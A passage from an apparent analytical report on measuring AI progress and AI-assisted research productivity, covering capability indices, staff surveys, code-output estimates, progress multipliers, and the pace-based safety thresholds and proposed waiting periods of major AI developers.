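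Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty in its index. It uses whichever capability benchmarks its staff regularly track, and says that another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Using benchmarks that staff already track is better than choosing them after seeing the results. Still, staff probably track the skills the company is trying to improve, so the index may rise faster than a broader measure would.

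Anthropic calculates a 95% interval by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. The resulting intervals are probably too narrow, because any two samples share most of their benchmarks, which makes the refits more similar to each other than to a fit on a new set of benchmarks. For a simple average of independent scores, the spread across such samples is only √(0.2 / 0.8), or half, of the true sampling error. An IRT index is more complicated than an average, but unless Anthropic corrects for this effect, the nine-point interval it reports for Claude Opus 5 might need to be nearly twice as wide.

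Outsiders have little to check these numbers against. Anthropic first published the AECI only as a chart, and *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses values read off that chart. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gave exact figures for that model and for Claude Mythos 5. It also explained that it refits the whole index for each report, so new values don't exactly match earlier ones, though the changes are well within the error bars.

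### What an index trigger would have to specify

A promise to strengthen security at a score of 165 would be incomplete unless the developer also specified which version of the index. If the developer freezes the set of benchmarks, the score keeps its meaning until models saturate them, perhaps a year or two later. Adding new benchmarks keeps the index useful, but can change the level of capability that a score of 165 represents.

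A reasonable compromise is to add benchmarks on a fixed schedule and recalculate the trigger using models scored on both the old and new sets, as with a revised task suite. The developer could also define the trigger relative to known models, such as "as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet". That is currently 170 on the ECI, and the definition would still work if the scale changed. Once a model crosses the trigger, the crossing should count even if a later fit lowers the model's score, since otherwise a developer could wait for a favourable revision.

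The rule must also specify whether the central estimate or the upper end of its interval has to reach the threshold. If the threshold were 156, Gemini 3 Pro would have been below it on Epoch's central estimate but above it at the upper end. Using the upper end triggers the safeguards 4.4 points earlier in this case, or about three and a half months at 15 points a year. That is a significant burden if the safeguards delay a product. But the developer can reduce it by running more benchmarks, which narrows the interval, whereas a rule based on the central estimate gives the developer no reason to measure the model well. For a safeguard against catastrophic harm, the upper end seems the better choice.

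Epoch scores a model only if at least four of its benchmark results are between 10% and 90%. A model that scored above 90% on nearly every benchmark would therefore have no ECI, so the rule should treat a missing score as crossing the threshold.

Whoever computes the index needs access to unreleased models. A developer has that access and can include private benchmarks, but it has a stake in the result. Epoch is more independent and publishes its method, although Google DeepMind paid for the original research and two of its staff co-wrote it. An outside organisation could compute the score before release from an agreed set of tests. Epoch tested Mythos Preview before its release, so such access is possible, but it would have to extend to models that a company uses only internally.

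The hardest step is linking a score to a safeguard. Index points have no meaning of their own, so the developer would have to run dangerous-capability tests on several generations of models, record the index score at which the results of each test became worrying, and set the trigger below that score with a margin for error. The margin would have to be wide because the data would cover only a few generations.

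An index could more easily replace the old testing intervals. At the paper's average value of k, the fourfold increase in effective compute that used to prompt a full round of tests at Anthropic corresponds to roughly six ECI points, though k varied enough between model families that the true figure could be anywhere from four to eight. A developer could run its full tests whenever a model's index score was well above that of the last fully tested model. Unlike compute, the score would reflect gains from post-training and better reasoning.

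The threshold for such a gate should be lower than six points because both scores contain measurement error. If Gemini 3 Pro's interval is typical, a model that is truly six points ahead would score less than six points higher about half the time, but less than three points higher only about 15% of the time. A three-point gate would also trigger some unnecessary tests, which is acceptable.

Anthropic already uses its index, the AECI, in safety decisions, though in a different way. Its policy sets a threshold for automated research at a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and the company uses the AECI to rule out that a model has reached it. It reasons that AI cannot be causing an acceleration if general capabilities are not accelerating. The company compares the slope of the index in two periods, so the arbitrary units cancel out. The index trend was part of its case that Opus 5 was below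 the threshold, but Anthropic gave more weight to its own staff's heavy use of the model.

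## Measured research productivity inside AI companies

Effective compute, task horizons and composite indices all describe a model. A developer can also measure how its own research changes when its staff use the model. People fear that automating AI research could cause a runaway speed-up, and this measurement is closer to that hazard than any benchmark is. But people use "productivity" for four different quantities, and one can be large while another is small.

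### From a faster task to faster progress

The speed-up on a task is the time it takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. The value of work done is how much more a person's output over a period such as a month is worth to their team with AI. Researcher uplift is narrower because it counts only useful research, averaged over everyone who does it. The progress multiplier covers AI progress as a whole, so it also depends on computing power.

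Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code and half on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. AI then lets her code four times as fast but doesn't help with the rest. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 62.5, with 50 hours of other work and 12.5 hours of coding, so she finishes projects only 1.6 times as fast. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

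The value of her work also rises 1.6-fold if she spends the time she saves on more projects. It rises by less if she spends that time on dashboards nobody would have asked for, even though she could truthfully report that AI had saved her weeks of coding. If all her colleagues gain as much as she does, researcher uplift is 1.6×. The company's progress speeds up by less, perhaps 1.3×, because the extra experiments have to share the same chips.

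### Randomised trials

A randomised trial gives the cleanest measure of speed on a task. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly decided which of their programming tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR puts the average overestimate at 40 percentage points.

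The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest, because the best models of the time had a task horizon of about an hour. The developers' misjudgement matters more today, because most current estimates of AI's effect on research come from asking people. Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's original task-horizon study, thinks inexperience with the tools explains part of the misjudgement.

According to Kwa, METR could no longer measure the gain with this kind of trial once AI became so useful that developers were reluctant to work without it. A trial limited to people who were willing to give up AI would probably miss those who gain the most from it. If a company's staff really work four times as fast with AI, the company would also lose about three weeks of work for each month a researcher spent in the control group.

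The measured speed-up also depends on the choice of tasks. Some tasks are worth doing only with AI, and speed-ups on them can be enormous. METR thinks the tasks in its 2025 trials probably fell between those developers would have chosen without AI and those they would have chosen with it. Even a clear result on speed would therefore be hard to convert into an estimate of value.

### Surveys of value and speed

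METR tried to separate value from speed in a survey of 349 technical workers, conducted from February to April 2026 and published in May. It asked them how many months equally valuable work would have taken without AI, how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would need to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The median answers on value ranged from 1.4× to 2×, while the median speed-up was 3×.

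Anthropic has surveyed its own staff several times, with a different group of people each time.

| Survey | Respondents | Quantity | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Engineers and researchers | Productivity | 1.5× |
| Anthropic, February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 16 technical staff | Productivity | 2×, with a range of 1.3× to 8× |
| Anthropic, March 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview) | 130 research staff | Output | About 4× |
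| METR, February–April 2026 | 349 technical workers | Value of work | 1.4× to 2× |
| METR, February–April 2026 | The same people | Speed | 3× |

The rise from 2× to 4× within about a month is too large to take at face value. Mythos Preview was a much better model than Opus 4.6, but survey answers also depend on who responds. Anthropic said the 2× figure was more modest than the results of its earlier surveys, which had focused on heavy users.

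The March poll described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* asked staff how much more they produced on projects they would have worked on anyway. That wording should exclude work such as unnecessary dashboards, but METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about all the tasks they did, including those they took on only because AI made them easy. Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below 4×.

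METR's results suggest how much lower the gain in value might be. Its respondents' answers on value were 47% to 67% of their answers on speed. If Anthropic's staff were really reporting speed, the same proportions would reduce their 4× figure to a gain in value of 1.9× to 2.7×. This is only a rough adjustment, because METR surveyed a different population and both of its numbers are self-reported.

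METR also has reasons to think its own figures are too high. Its staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group in the survey, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public output for only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only one of the seven seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, and METR thought even that was better described as an increase in output than in value.

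The sample was also far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR paid about 70% of the participants. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers, who may judge their colleagues' gains more accurately than the colleagues themselves do.

How survey answers change over time may be more informative than their level. METR's respondents put the value gain at 1.3× for March 2025 and 2× for March 2026, and forecast 2.5× for March 2027. But they gave all three estimates in a single survey, so the trend reflects memory and expectation. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would show whether the gains they later report match their forecasts.

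### The survey behind Anthropic's February risk report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. Its automated research tests were mostly saturated by then. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the company relied primarily on a survey of 16 staff for this conclusion.

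The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with three months of modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools, had a better than 50% chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed it did.

Five of the 16 had originally given a different answer. Anthropic messaged them to ask what they meant, and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five never answered the question directly, and METR found that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been 15 noes, some of them after a follow-up, and one missing answer.

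The survey's design is a more serious problem than the miscounted answer. Anthropic followed up only with respondents whose answers implied higher risk, so the follow-ups could lower the apparent risk but not raise it. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on these respondents, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Staff could also see from the survey's title and opening line that the company would use it to decide whether the model had reached a dangerous level. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

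The answer options were also too coarse. The lowest was below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 1%. The sample was small, too. Even if Anthropic had picked 16 staff at random and all had answered no, up to 17% of its technical staff could still have disagreed, at the 95% confidence level.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but did not think the report contained enough evidence to show this. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the absence, after months of public use, of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option for probabilities below 1%. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but did not, and it made no redactions.

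METR also objected to asking whether a model could replace a researcher. A model could speed up research dramatically without being able to do that, for example by writing all the code and running all the experiments while people chose the direction. Evidence that staff are hard to replace therefore doesn't rule out accelerating progress.

### Counting code, experiments and agents

Companies can measure productivity without self-reports by counting what their staff produce. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026, its engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per person per day into the company's shared codebase as in an earlier period. It gives that period as 2021 to 2025 in one place and as 2024 in another. Output per person was flat from 2021 to 2024, so the choice among those years hardly matters, but including 2025 would raise the baseline a little.

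Anthropic calls the 8× figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, some of it for work that people would not otherwise have done. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the supervising engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The speed-up was huge, but the fixes were presumably worth much less than four years of an engineer's normal work, or Anthropic would have assigned someone to them earlier.

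As Anthropic produced more code, its human reviewers could not keep up, and code review became a bottleneck. The company now has an automated reviewer check proposed changes. This removes a limit on output, but a rising code count may now include more code that no person has read.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an AI agent's running time. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than humans worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000.

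These figures show how quickly staff are adopting agents, but they measure running time, so eight hours spent on a dead end count as much as eight hours spent solving a problem. OpenAI also found that people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of the text that agents produced.

The number of experiments is a closer measure of research progress. In August 2026, each researcher who ran experiments was running more of them than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI's computing power also grew significantly over that period, so the company can't attribute the whole increase to AI assistance. It expects overall progress to speed up less than its measures of activity, and gives no estimate of researcher uplift or of the progress multiplier.

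### Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's code

In July 2026, Kwa used Anthropic's 8× figure to estimate researcher uplift, which he defines as how many times faster everyone would have to work at everything to get the same benefit. His main assumption is that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research. If so, the amount of code they choose to write is evidence of how useful that code is.

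He starts with a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard way for economists to model output that needs more than one input:

Y = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

Y is research output and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa assumes that β is 0.5, that a line of code is as useful as it used to be, and that AI does not help with other work. If code output rises by a factor M and other work stays the same, researcher uplift is:

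U = M^β = 8^0.5 = 2.83

This model fixes how easily researchers can substitute one kind of work for the other, so Kwa also tries a more general model with an adjustable elasticity of substitution, σ. Code can largely replace other work when σ is high, but is of little use without matching amounts of it when σ is low.

| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
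|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114× | 3.5% | 2.56× |
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

Uplift barely changes with σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, because two effects offset each other. If code needs a lot of other work to be useful (low σ), researchers move most of their coding time to that other work, so only an enormous speed-up in coding could explain eight times the code. If code can replace other work (high σ), researchers spend more time coding, so a much smaller speed-up explains the same output. Kwa doubts that Anthropic's staff code more than 23 times as fast or spend less than 17% of their time on code, so he considers values of σ below 0.5 unlikely.

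The result is far more sensitive to β. Kwa keeps it at 0.5 throughout, which he describes as roughly the median of what people he asks find reasonable, but he acknowledges substantial uncertainty about it. In the Cobb-Douglas version, uplift is exactly 2× if researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, and 4.3× if they spent 70%. Anthropic could probably reduce this uncertainty by surveying its researchers about how they used to spend their time.

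Kwa next refines his estimate by splitting code into low-stakes and high-stakes parts and assuming that the speed-up on high-stakes code is only the cube root of the speed-up on the rest. Uplift then falls to between 2.33× and 2.66×, depending on how much of the original coding was low-stakes.

AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing Anthropic's 8× by 1.83 leaves about 4.4 times as much useful code. The model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift between 1.84× and 2.08×, so this plausible correction alone puts the 2× conclusion in doubt.

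Kwa replies that wordier code can't explain most of the recent growth, because AI already wrote most of the code in the last quarter of 2025. Code output per person was then 2.5 times the old level. It rose to 5.8 times the old level in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after, and he sees no sign that the newer models are much wordier. His best estimate is that coding agents alone give an uplift of about 2.5×. If AI also made other work 1.3 times as fast, the basic model would give 3.2×.

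Others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, objected to concluding so much from a single metric. He suggested that AI might use 1.5 times as many lines for the same purpose and that half of the code might have very little value, which would leave about 2.5 times as much real code. With β at 0.5, that would be an uplift of only 1.6×.

The assumption that people use their time well may also be wrong. Someone who doesn't believe that so much extra code could be useful can reverse Kwa's argument and conclude that Anthropic's staff are writing too much of it. They might do so because coding with agents can be fun and lines of code are easy to show as an achievement. The count also covers everyone who contributes code, so if product teams wrote most of the extra lines, research would have gained less than the average suggests.

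Kwa's model is still clearly better than quoting the 8× figure alone, because it shows which facts would change the estimate. An uplift somewhat above 2× seems more likely than not, but his statement that all the models predict more than 2× holds only if β has the value he chose and new code is as useful per line as old code.

### Why fourfold uplift can mean less than twofold progress

Anthropic's threshold is doubled progress, so the company has to convert researcher uplift into a progress multiplier before comparing the two. In April 2026, it estimated a multiplier below 2×, even though its staff had reported about fourfold uplift.

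Compute is the main reason for the difference. Anthropic points out that researchers need to test promising ideas at scale. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 experiments a month. If AI lets its researchers prepare 400, they can still run only 100. They can choose the most promising ones and waste fewer runs on bugs, so progress speeds up, but by much less than fourfold. Anthropic also expects diminishing returns to research effort over time.

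The simplest formula for the conversion assumes a constant elasticity:

progress multiplier = U^a

Here a is the percentage by which progress speeds up when researcher output rises by 1%, with compute unchanged. Anthropic has not published its value of a. It did estimate that a doubling of progress would require uplift roughly ten times larger than it observed, or about 40×. As an illustration, the formula then gives:

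a = ln 2 / ln 40 = 0.19

The present multiplier would be 4^0.19, or about 1.3×.

Kwa cites a much higher exponent suggested by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt estimates that progress might depend on researchers' labour with an exponent of 0.55 and on compute with an exponent of 0.45. Doubling the rate of progress would then need only 3.52× uplift. Kwa's basic estimate of 2.83× uplift would speed up progress by 1.77×, and the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported would speed it up by 2.1×, which is already over the threshold.

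Anthropic's statement is also compatible with a present multiplier above 1.3× if the elasticity isn't constant. Extra researcher output might help a lot at first and then hit a limit set by compute. One curve of this kind is:

progress multiplier = (0.55 × U^(−1.125) + 0.45)^(−1/1.125)

The numbers are again illustrative, chosen so that 40× uplift gives a doubling. An uplift of 4× now gives 1.7×, and unlimited uplift would give only slightly more than 2×. The next table compares the three curves.

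| Researcher uplift | Constant exponent of 0.19 | Compute sets a limit | Constant exponent of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.1× | 1.4× | 1.5× |
| 2.83× | 1.2× | 1.5× | 1.8× |
| 4× | 1.3× | 1.7× | 2.1× |
| 10× | 1.5× | 1.9× | 3.5× |
| 40× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 7.6× |

The choice of curve matters at least as much as the disagreement over uplift. At 4× uplift, the multiplier could be from 1.3× to 2.1×, depending on the curve. If uplift is only 1.6×, as Rush's figures suggest, the multiplier would be between 1.1× and 1.3×. Public evidence in spring 2026 suggested that AI had less than doubled the pace of Anthropic's research, but it was not enough to settle the question. In August, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

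METR later estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. If the estimate refers to overall progress, the lowest exponent, 0.19, would require roughly 30× uplift, far more than staff typically report. An exponent of 0.55 would require only 3.2×.

OpenAI has some indirect evidence that compute is scarce. In August 2026, it restricted research on its Astra model for security reasons, and the chips allocated to models of that class in the training work it analysed fell by 59% in a week. Researchers quickly shifted chips to other models, offsetting about 85% of the fall. We would expect this if researchers had more experiments waiting than chips to run them on. The exponent can't be estimated from this, though, because OpenAI did not measure how much the displaced research would have contributed.

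The progress multiplier counts only the contribution of AI assistance, so progress can be fast even when the multiplier is low, because companies are also buying more chips. Kwa estimates that compute is tripling every year, which by itself would raise total research input by about 1.6× a year with Greenblatt's exponents. If compute grew eightfold over two years while uplift reached 3.52×, progress would be 5.1 times as fast, but AI assistance alone would only double it. Anthropic excludes compute growth because it wants to detect the feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development, but people who have to adapt to new models will experience the combined pace.

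A company could measure the role of compute more directly by giving randomly chosen research teams extra chips for a few months and comparing their results with those of other teams. Managers would have to judge the results without knowing which teams had received the chips. The estimate would be noisy because discoveries are rare. But participants would not have to give up AI, and even a rough estimate could rule out one end of the range between 0.19 and 0.55.

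## Safety thresholds defined by the pace of AI progress

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have a safety threshold that depends on how fast AI is improving. All three companies worry that automated AI research could bring other dangerous capabilities before anyone can prepare for them. A rate is harder to define than a capability, though, because someone has to choose a starting point, a measure of progress and a way to separate AI's contribution from other causes.

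### The three thresholds

A company can cross the automated-research threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", for which Anthropic must see, or expect to see, AI capabilities improve twice as fast as before, automated research must plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

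Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reaches the highest level, Critical, if it produces a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. A superhuman AI research scientist would also reach this level.

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), a model reaches the acceleration level once people have used it to speed up AI development and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result. The framework doesn't give a number for this acceleration. It sets a separate, higher level for a model that can fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost.

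| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up | 2× | 5× | "Substantially" faster |
| Baseline | Both the pace it would expect and the fastest extended pace seen without significant AI help | 2024 | "Historical rates" |
| What has to speed up | Aggregate AI capabilities | Generational model improvements | AI progress |
| Minimum duration | None | "Several months" | None |
| AI's role | Plausibly a substantial cause | The cause | The cause |

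The companies also differ in what they do when a model reaches the threshold. OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before external release or high-risk internal use, but not for further development. Anthropic plans measures such as logging and analysing all critical AI development work. It also promises to delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, but only if it is clearly ahead of its competitors or they have all made such a case themselves.

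Google recommends less security for its acceleration level than for full automation. It expects the speed-up to come from models built into the way a company works, so a thief who took only the weights would gain less. This argument is reasonable, and it shows that a pace threshold, unlike the others, depends on how fast a whole company does research, which no test of a single model can measure.

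### What Anthropic means by doubling

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of improvement.

The two readings led to opposite conclusions at the time. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain in output, which would easily have crossed a productivity threshold, but the company estimated that overall progress had sped up less than twofold.

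Doubling the pace of exponential growth squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, normal progress is a ninefold gain each year, so doubling the pace would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year, not an 18-fold one.

In July, Anthropic also clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes. Suppose a capability index has been rising 15 points a year, but would now rise only 7 without AI tools because the easy improvements have run out. AI has then more than doubled progress compared with a world without it, but the index is still rising 15 points a year. Anthropic argues that if other factors keep slowing progress as much as AI speeds it up, the trend could well continue instead of accelerating.

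That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect the start of a runaway process. But the balance could end quickly, for example if the company acquired much more computing power, and by then AI would already be responsible for over half of the company's progress. The progress multiplier from the last section would show this dependence, but Anthropic's threshold would not.

Frequent revisions are themselves a problem. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August risk report, Mowshowitz predicts that a developer whose model technically crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Anthropic made its July revision public and gave a reason for it, but the revision did rule out one way of crossing the threshold. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

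### Testing the definitions

Whether progress crosses a pace-based threshold can depend on the choice of baseline. METR's task horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months in November 2026. That is 1.9 times as fast as the seven-month doubling time METR first reported for 2019 to 2025, but only 1.2 times as fast as its later estimate of 131 days for models released since 2023.

Anthropic's current wording supports the second comparison, because the new pace must be double the fastest extended pace seen without significant help from AI. "Extended" means at least three model generations, so one unusually good model can't set the baseline. This is a better baseline than the pace from 2018 to 2024. According to Ho and colleagues' index, capabilities began rising almost twice as fast around April 2024, when AI was probably doing little of the research. A baseline that averaged the years before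 and after that speed-up would make it too easy to attribute the speed-up to automation.

Anthropic has to decide when AI's contribution became significant. Its baseline is the fastest pace before that point, so choosing a later date can raise the baseline but never lower it. OpenAI avoids this problem by using a fixed year, although the pace changed during that year. Google's "historical rates" could refer to almost any period.

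None of the three definitions specifies how to measure progress. "Aggregate capabilities" suggests a composite index, and Anthropic uses one, but a different index or a set of task horizons could give a different ratio. "Generational improvement" is even less precise, since companies decide what to call a new generation and how much better it has to be.

Only OpenAI requires the acceleration to last. Anthropic's three generations apply to the baseline, so in principle Anthropic could declare a doubling after one large jump, or before any jump if it expected one. In practice, a company would probably want to see more than one model before accepting a conclusion with such serious consequences.

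Separating AI's contribution from that of people and compute is the hardest part. Anthropic's example of an 81-fold year could come about in several ways:

| Source of the gain | Normal year | More compute and better algorithms | Better algorithms only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 3× | 9× | 3× |
| Algorithms | 3× | 9× | 27× |
| Total | 9× | 81× | 81× |

In the middle case, half the acceleration comes from buying more chips. The extra chips probably also helped researchers find better algorithms, so AI's share could be well under half. In the last case, all the acceleration comes from algorithms, but a burst of hiring or one lucky discovery could have caused it. The totals alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

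Anthropic requires only that automation plausibly contributed a lot to the speed-up, so uncertainty favours acting. This is probably the best feature of its definition. OpenAI and Google require AI to have caused the speed-up but set no standard of proof, so either company could put off acting until it had conclusive evidence, which might never come. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of Google's update, also criticises the company's reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

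### Whether OpenAI's threshold can be falsified

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that nobody could show whether OpenAI had crossed its fivefold threshold. OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement, explained how to tell whether two improvements are equivalent, or said how long "several months" is. Estimates of algorithmic progress are very uncertain, and recent gains from post-training are even harder to measure. The post adds that outside organisations had evaluated every tracked risk in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card except self-improvement.

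The best reply is that even rough measurements would reveal a fivefold speed-up. If time horizons had been doubling every 131 days, they would start doubling every 26 days. After six months they would be more than a hundred times as long, so a horizon of 27 hours would have grown to over a working year. METR would run out of tasks well before then, but people would almost certainly notice the speed-up anyway.

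A rough calculation partly supports this reply. Epoch AI's estimate of algorithmic progress had a 95% interval whose top was 3.2 times its bottom. If researchers could measure the pace before and after a change with the same precision, and the two errors were independent, the ratio between the paces would be uncertain by a factor of about 2.3 in either direction.

| Estimated speed-up | 95% interval |
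|---|---|
| 2× | 0.9× to 4.5× |
| 5× | 2.2× to 11× |

The researchers could be confident that progress had accelerated if their estimate was 5×, though not that the acceleration had reached fivefold. An estimate of 2× would not rule out a slight slowdown. A few months of data would probably give wider intervals, but a company with good internal records could get narrower ones. On measurement alone, the objection therefore applies more strongly to Anthropic's threshold than to OpenAI's.

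But detecting a large acceleration isn't enough to enforce the rule. If the estimate were 4×, OpenAI could define "generational" to put it on either side of the threshold, and nobody could prove it wrong. The company could mostly fix this by specifying the benchmarks, the gain that counts as a generation, and the number of months.

The post proposes triggering the safeguard at a level of capability instead of a rate of progress. OpenAI would have to halt when an independent body found that a model's 50% task horizon had passed two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading conference. At METR's November pace, public models would go from 27 hours to two working months (320 hours) in about 13 months. This rule doesn't require a baseline or an estimate of AI's contribution. It would have the weaknesses of task horizons, including their bias towards tidy tasks,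 but the number would be published, so outsiders could debate it.

### Early warning or late confirmation

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes its threshold as "a potential early warning" of a feedback loop in which AI improves AI ever faster, producing an effective scaleup of between 10³ and 10¹⁰ times within a year. How early the warning comes depends on what counts as normal progress. The table uses Anthropic's example and its two rough estimates for 2018 to 2024.

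| Normal yearly gain | At double the pace | At five times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 9× (Anthropic's example) | 81× | 59,000× |
| 12× (compute and algorithms) | 144× | 249,000× |
| 35× (post-training included) | 1,225× | 53 million× |

In the first two rows, a doubled pace is well below the dangerous range, so the description fits. If post-training counts, a doubled pace reaches the bottom of the range. A fivefold pace is within the range in every row, so reaching OpenAI's threshold would confirm that the danger had arrived. OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator. Six months at five times the normal pace equals 30 months of progress at the normal pace, which the critical post rounds up to about three years.

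Crossing Anthropic's threshold could also be a warning sign of faster research in other fields, because AI research suits current models unusually well. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the August report, one person Anthropic interviewed thought AI had sped up robotics research by about 10%, and physical bottlenecks were limiting the effect on biotechnology.

A company can observe a rate only after some progress has happened, so a measured doubling gives early warning only if the feedback loop develops more slowly than the company can detect it. Suppose the pace reaches double the baseline in January and doubles again every six months, and the company needs six months of results to be sure of the first doubling. By July the pace is four times the baseline, or 9⁴ = 6,561-fold a year in Anthropic's example, which is inside the dangerous range. About 17 months' worth of normal progress has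 happened in those six months. If the pace had stayed at double, only 12 months' worth would have happened, and the warning would still have been useful.

Anthropic can avoid some of this delay because its threshold also covers an expected doubling. But the decision then depends on a forecast, and the company has not said what evidence would be enough. SiliconANGLE reported in August that Anthropic considered the threshold unmet but was less confident than before. The next month, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. The two statements are compatible, since progress can be much faster without being twice as fast, but the policy gives no method for converting such an impression into a ratio.

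According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. The policy also covers weapons and misaligned models, so the activation doesn't necessarily mean that the pace of AI progress had doubled.

As written, Google's acceleration level is reached only after the acceleration has happened. Google does set earlier "alert thresholds", which may use test results and expert opinion, and it may lower them or test more often if rapid progress is eroding its safety margin. Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds could trigger weaker safeguards, but its policy doesn't include any for automated research. It should add some, because a doubling is a reasonable deadline for finishing the strongest protections but too late to start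 building them.

### Amodei's waiting period

In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own AI research. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day version and that the delay could grow over time.

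A waiting period applies before the new model has sped anything up, so nobody has to confirm an acceleration or work out what caused it. A fixed wait also slows development more as progress gets faster, since 14 days is a tenth of a 20-week model generation but half of a four-week one.

The effect may still be small. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the idea in a model of AI takeoff built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two.

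The rule also needs to specify which models it covers. Anthropic's commitment, as quoted by Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". The wording doesn't include a measure of capability or a minimum improvement. This works for a voluntary experiment because the company can wait whenever it is in doubt. A law that applied only to much stronger models would need a numerical threshold, or companies could disagree with regulators about whether it covered each release.

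The threshold would be a gap between two models' scores, which is easier to measure than a change in the rate of progress. For example, the law could require a waiting period for any model that scores at least three points higher on a named composite index than the last model that completed a waiting period. If the comparison were with the most recent model instead, a company could avoid the rule through a series of small improvements. The law would also have to define when training ends, because a company that started the waiting period at an early snapshot could complete it before the final model existed.

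## Anthropic's use of an index slope to detect acceleration

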